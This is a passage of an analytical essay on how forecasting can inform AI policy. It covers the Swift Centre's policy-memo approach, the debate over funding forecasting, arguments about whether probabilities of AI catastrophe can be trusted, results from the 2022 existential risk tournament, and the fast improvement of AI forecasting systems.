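Newport's answer is to give officials a document they can use. He describes eight stages from problem to policy. Someone identifies an issue, and campaigners, researchers or companies give it publicity, which he calls "oxygen". Officials start to monitor it and may then escalate it by writing to senior leaders. The leaders give a steer, such as telling officials to ignore the issue or to come back with options. Officials then write advice that sets out options and recommends one. The leaders decide, and officials implement the decision by drafting a law, building a business case or opening a consultation.

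He argues that most work on AI safety goes into the first two stages, largely as long reports on technical risks that make suggestions without addressing the difficulties of carrying them out. An official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation has little use for such a report. Newport says he has had the most success going directly to the sixth stage with finished advice, or even to the eighth with a draft law. A finished document skips several of the handovers between stages, and at each handover someone may misunderstand the idea or give it a lower priority.

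He accepts that somebody has to do the early work, but this method is in tension with his diagnosis. If officials do not know which risks to examine, they need help with the first few stages, and a polished submission on the wrong risk doesn't provide it. Outsiders also know less than the department about its budget, its legal powers and its minister's promises. The method seems best suited to an issue that ministers already consider urgent but that nobody in the department has had time to work on.

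The Swift Centre tested the approach in 2026 with a competition on AI policy. Its forecasters supplied five forecasts with detailed reasons, all about possible events in the next 18 to 24 months:

- how autonomously the most advanced AI systems would be able to act
- whether AI would bring structural changes to jobs in British finance and IT
- whether an AI investment bubble would burst
- what G20 countries would decide about weapons that act without human control
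- whether language models would help to cause a biological attack or outbreak

Entrants chose one forecast and wrote to a named political leader as a policy adviser would. Newport's template was three or four pages long and modelled on the submissions British ministers receive. Entrants had to give the background, up to three options with their risks, costs and means of implementation, and a recommendation. Doing nothing could be one of the options, and entrants could disagree with the forecast if they explained why. Judges from Britain and the United States, with experience ranging from energy and military affairs to AI policy, graded the 29 entries. Newport picked out entries on India's exposure to a crash in AI chip shares, British doctrine on autonomous weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and deaths from outbreaks linked to language models.

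The Centre published the forecasts and all the submissions on an open dashboard. Newport's own account of the results doesn't include any of the probabilities or name any official who acted on an entry. According to that account, the Centre still planned to get the best advice to decision makers. Some of the forecasts may not be settled until early 2028.

The competition also left the harder of Newport's two predictions to the entrants. The Centre's forecasters estimated how likely each event was, and the entrants had to judge how much each option would change that likelihood. An entrant might recommend stricter checks on language models to prevent an outbreak, but a minister would want to know how much those checks would lower the risk, and the Centre had not asked its forecasters to estimate this. The entries therefore show that people can turn a forecast into a document in the right format,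 but they provide much less evidence about whether the advice would have worked. Writing one is still useful practice for newcomers to AI policy, which was one of Newport's aims.

### The argument over money

Newport wrote his essay for a prize on how to turn forecasting into better decisions. The trader who wrote *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* thinks this question wrongly starts with a tool and then looks for a problem, and compares forecasting to cryptocurrency in this respect. The trader estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. They could justify the early grants as long shots that might pay off enormously, but donors who make such bets have to stop when the bets fail. The same movement can point to about 200,000 lives saved by malaria nets and hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. The trader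 sees nothing comparable from forecasting, and suspects that donors keep funding it because it has become part of the movement's culture.

Newport agreed with much of this. In his reply, he said that forecasting had probably received too much money, and that most of it had gone to the wrong things, platforms and research. He would spend some hundreds of thousands of dollars on keeping public platforms such as Metaculus running. He argued that donors had never funded the work of getting forecasting used inside institutions. In his essay, he wrote that before he joined the Centre, the Bank of England and a training team that covers 50,000 British policy officials had been interested in workshops, but he could not raise the money for them.

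He also said that the Centre had informed decisions at leading AI laboratories and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. He was about to start a secondment with one of the country's most influential decision-making committees. His public profile lists Google DeepMind among the organisations he has worked with, but he did not identify the minister, the policy or the committee. When a participant in the discussion worried that helping AI laboratories might do more harm than good, Newport replied that he could not go into specifics and compared the work to testing models for dangerous behaviour.

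All of this may be true, and confidentiality is normal in such work, but so far only the Centre vouches for it. Even on Newport's account, we learn that important people wanted advice, but not what any of them did differently afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute also relies on confidential examples, but outsiders can partly check one of its others. Participants in its tournament on existential risk predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, then invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its public announcement. The institute says it was told that the tournament had played a role in the decision.

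Other replies defended forecasting on different grounds. The Founders Pledge researcher had investigated a grant for a forecasting team at a security think tank and reported that almost everyone interviewed saw good forecasts as a side effect. Like Newport, they valued the process of writing useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. The researcher doubted that further precision was worth paying for, but thought it too early to conclude that forecasting had failed.

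Donors have already begun to withdraw. Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated forecasting fund, which had granted $15.9 million in 2025, though the trader still expected Coefficient Giving to give at least $5 million a year to forecasting through other programmes. The Future Fund, which had supported the field earlier, has also closed. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, about a small research group that builds forecasting tools, notes that both funds closed fairly quickly and that raising money for such work has been hard.

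The trader's essay listed the Centre among the organisations that had received millions of dollars for forecasting research and teaching. Newport called this a factual error and said most of the Centre's earnings came from projects for organisations that wanted to use forecasts in their decisions. The trader said the claim came from adding up entries in Coefficient Giving's spreadsheets, and promised to correct it.

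But the $2 million in the EA Forum's entry on the Centre came from a different donor, the Future Fund. Scott Alexander wrote more cautiously in July 2022, in a passage preserved in an archive of his writing, that it "looks like" the fund had spent $2 million on setting up the Centre, through one of the outside experts it had authorised to make grants. The fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November, so the Centre may not have received or kept the full amount. Newport also joined after the Centre was founded, and may have been thinking only of its more recent income. He does not mention the award in his reply, and only the Centre's accounts could show how much of it the Centre received and kept.

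How well the Centre does on Story's own test of whether anyone will pay depends partly on where its money comes from. If most of its income comes from clients, the Centre has found some of the buyers Story said were missing. But if a founding grant covered most of its costs, it may have sold those clients forecasts at prices it could not have offered without its donor.

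## How far forecasts can be trusted on fast and unprecedented change

Story's proposals assume that forecasters can give a reliable probability once they have the right question. This assumption may be false for the events people fear most from AI, because nothing like them has happened before. Story did not discuss AI catastrophe in his Telling the Future interview or in his essay *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*. Applying his approach to AI catastrophe therefore tests it on a problem he has not claimed it can handle.

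The pandemic is the closest Story comes to an example of fast and unprecedented change. In the essay, he recalls that his superforecaster friends worked out useful things early about masks, airborne transmission and lockdowns. One of them was telling people to plan for a vaccine while British politicians were calling the health minister deluded for expecting one soon. They shared most of these views on Twitter, in private briefings and in group chats, and few came from answers on a forecasting platform. Story compares forecasting tournaments to medieval jousting, which showed who was good at fighting but was no way to fight a battle. The Swift Centre therefore asks people with good scores on ordinary questions to explain something larger.

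Forecasts of fast and unprecedented change can be trusted only if forecasters' skill carries over to such change. It may well have carried over to Covid-19, although Story's examples are a friend's recollections and he lists no failures. But Covid-19 was not entirely unprecedented, because the world had seen pandemics and vaccines before.

### The case against a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how much rarer large ones should be. People have looked for past cases that could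 inform estimates for AI too, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory doesn't help much either. Some researchers estimate how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but the comparison relies on shaky assumptions and doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

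A forecaster without past cases or a theory can still ask to be trusted on their record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe an unexplained prediction that aliens will land within a year. They also argue that a record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters answering different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that they give 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The second forecaster's average Brier score is worse by about one three-millionth of a point. It would take around a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

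That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, which would suggest that the 1% estimates were too high. So a record can expose inflated estimates of small risks, but a good record on 300 possible coups and epidemics would not show whether the skill extends to AI. The lack of comparable cases is the stronger part of the argument.

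Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the existing estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They also argue that a forecaster who is unsure of the figure will sensibly report the top of the range, because the logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who puts zero on an event that then happens. This second argument is weaker. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the report with the best expected score under either rule is about 0.5%. That is near the top of the range, but it is also the average of the two possibilities and the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

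Their conclusion is narrower than the essay's title suggests. They object to governments relying on such forecasts for burdensome policies, such as restricting the open release of AI models, because the people affected are entitled to a reason they can examine. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them. Story and Newport would agree that a minister needs the reasons behind a forecast as well as the number.

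### What officials do without one

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argued that publishing estimates is useful in practice because people in policy debates rarely state how large they think a risk is. Even if experts and accurate forecasters both turn out to be wrong, a report of what they believe lets readers say whether they are more or less worried, and explain why.

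Policymakers who go without a forecast still make a judgement about the risk, and leaving it unstated makes it harder to challenge. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting only if the risk is above 1%. A minister who turns it down is acting as if the risk is lower, whether or not anyone has written down a figure.

This shows that officials can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't show that forecasters would judge it better. A tournament median could give a guess more authority than it deserves. Officials can rely less on the median by looking for measures that make sense across most of the range of estimates. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents might be worthwhile whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. The case for banning the open release of powerful models is more likely to depend on where in that range the risk falls, which nobody can say.

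Tetlock has defended the same point against Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events with enormous effects. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, report that Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade", on the grounds that tournaments cannot measure extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues answer that this was never the aim, since the intelligence agencies wanted better answers to short-run questions. They think the dispute mixes up two matters. One is how well forecasters distinguish real threats from harmless ones, and the other is how readily a government should sound the alarm. Their illustration uses rough figures for forecasters' skill on ordinary questions:

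| Real threats caught | Harmless threats that set off an alarm, with superforecasters | The same, with ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Taleb wants governments to work near the bottom of the table, where they miss almost no threats but accept many false alarms. Superforecasters help much less there, because they barely reduce false alarms for a government that insists on catching 99% of threats, whereas they halve them for one content to catch half.

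Tetlock and colleagues object that even a very cautious government needs some way to dismiss far-fetched fears. Otherwise anyone with a worst-case story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Dismissing such a story involves judging its probability, so it would help to do that well. The argument is persuasive, but they concede that they expect superforecasting methods to help less as events become rarer, with the benefit falling towards zero. In 2022 nobody had tested how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

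Their case is stronger for early warnings. They ask what a prudent American president would have done if intelligence briefings in autumn 2019 had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a measured track record. Forecasters may be able to give similar warnings about AI by predicting nearer-term events that would make a catastrophe more likely.

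### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested forecasters on near and distant events in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. Over four stages, they made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other. Because no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

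The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Forecasts also varied within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the median forecast for extinction from any cause at 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts.

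Few people changed their minds in those months, despite the bonuses. In the discussion below the announcement, former participants blamed some of this on the format. They argued in written comments with largely anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion about who produces the higher estimates.

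A survey of the public suggests a more basic problem, which is that estimates can depend on how the question is worded. When researchers asked for the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, the estimates were six orders of magnitude lower than when they asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected the tournament's participants to be less easily swayed, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a tenfold effect, enough to move the experts' median from 3% to 0.3%, would remove most of their disagreement with the superforecasters.

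By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Their records therefore give an official no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

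More results may not settle which camp is right about extinction. The tournament's report found that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both camps expect much the same in the next few years, results from those years will do little to show which is right. Other evidence is mixed. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk, while a commenter noticed that several forecasters with outstanding results in Alexander's annual contests gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster, though the commenter called this a tiny sample.

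### Forecasts of AI progress

The tournament's underestimates of AI progress raise doubts about Story's method of selecting people by their general forecasting record. Superforecasters learn to start from base rates, which works well on most political questions but can mislead them when the thing they are forecasting speeds up.

The experts also expected too little progress, so replacing the forecasters with them would not have solved the problem. An official asking about the pace of AI would do better to consult both groups and assume that both may be underestimating it.

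The superforecasters' 0.38% isn't necessarily too low. A forecaster who chose a low figure because powerful AI seemed far off should now raise it, but one who expects people to keep control of such systems has less reason to. An official would need to know which of these beliefs led to the forecast, which the median doesn't show.

Asking for forecasts under several assumptions about speed is one way to show the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* did this for many of the questions in a survey conducted in May and June 2026, which showed readers part of the extra risk that comes from rapid progress. The experts and superforecasters surveyed thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, and people could score the forecast afterwards, which they couldn't do after extinction.

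### The Centre's own record

*Swift Centre*, an entry in the online Longterm Wiki, reports that the Centre's public forecasts scored 0.115 on 13 questions that resolved in 2025, which looks good beside the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. But the successes that Newport (2026) lists in UnHerd are mostly cases in which a feared event did not happen. India and Pakistan did not fight a major war, H5N1 bird flu did not cause a devastating pandemic, and the oil market withstood the conflict between Israel and Iran. Newport also says the Centre noticed the growing risk of American involvement in Venezuela weeks before the mainstream press. The wiki entry credits the Centre with admitting that it failed to foresee a fall in Chinese imports of liquefied natural gas.

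A low score is easy to get when most of the events on a list are unlikely. Someone who knew nothing about 13 events and gave each a 10% chance would score 0.01 if none happened, 0.072 if one did and 0.133 if two did. The Centre's 0.115 could therefore reflect considerable skill or very little, depending on how many of the events occurred and how uncertain they looked beforehand. A fair test would compare its forecasts with someone else's on the same 13 questions.

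Even then, 13 questions would be too few. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, over 50 questions, a forecaster whose forecasts contain a good deal of random error would still beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time.

We can learn very little from the score about how well the Centre would forecast an AI catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters gave identical answers to the 13 questions, then answered a fourteenth about a catastrophe, one saying 0.38% and the other 3%. If nothing happened, their average scores would differ by less than one ten-thousandth. Yet the second forecaster's estimate is about eight times the first's, and they would give opposite advice about a measure worth buying only if the risk is above 1%.

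Newport also chose several AI questions for 2026, including whether a system would pass 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and whether a freely available Chinese model would beat Western ones at long, independent tasks. Questions like these could show whether the Centre can judge the pace of AI, but the article gives no percentages for them, so readers can't score the Centre's forecasts.

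### Forecasts for eight dollars

AI systems can now make such forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one whether a research effort would halve the number of colds by 2040. It produced a reasoned forecast with 212 sources in five minutes for $8.

AI forecasting systems have improved quickly. In 2025, models beat the crowd but trailed expert forecasters on the 464 questions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. The best comparison since then is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI models on events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the median member of the public fell from second to twenty-second in its rankings in the year to October 2025. By spring 2026 the best model was within about 0.017 Brier points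 of the superforecasters, according to Mentat's *The forecasting gap, in Brier points*, and the institute projected that AI would match them later in the year. Shortly before the institute published an earlier update, Nate Silver had guessed that this would take 10 to 15 years.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* stresses that the benchmark compares AI with a superforecaster baseline from 2024. Newer models have answered later questions, which may have been easier or harder. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem, but the cleanest comparison would give both sides the same questions on the same day. The objection casts doubt on the exact date when AI catches up, but not on its rapid improvement. Superforecasters themselves expect that improvement to continue, and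 their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than experts or the public expected.

Cheap AI forecasts would solve some of the problems Story describes. He puts the cost of an internal tournament or market at six figures at least, much of it spent on writing questions and keeping players interested. AI forecasts don't depend on players' interest, so a company could get one on a dull merger that no employee would bet on. An official could request forecasts for a dozen versions of a policy before a meeting and run them again when a new model came out. Forecasts about AI go out of date so quickly that being able to rerun them may matter more than a slightly better Brier score.

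The systems can also help with the wording of questions. Alexander's flagged that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so the result might be impossible to verify, and suggested an easier target and a comparison of the possible treatments. But Alexander had chosen the subject. Story wants forecasters to warn clients about dangers they have not considered, and a ministry could try to get such warnings by having AI screen thousands of possible threats. The trade-off in Tetlock's table would then apply. At the skill level of superforecasters, a setting that caught only half the real threats would produce 1,600 false alarms from 10,000 harmless possibilities. Someone would still have to decide which warnings deserved a minister's time.

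ForecastBench's questions cover subjects such as elections, economic figures, sport and weather, so high scores on it don't show that an AI system can estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe any better than people can. A low price doesn't give officials a reason to use an AI system's forecasts either. The American intelligence agencies' own prediction market was accurate, but analysts hardly ever cited it.
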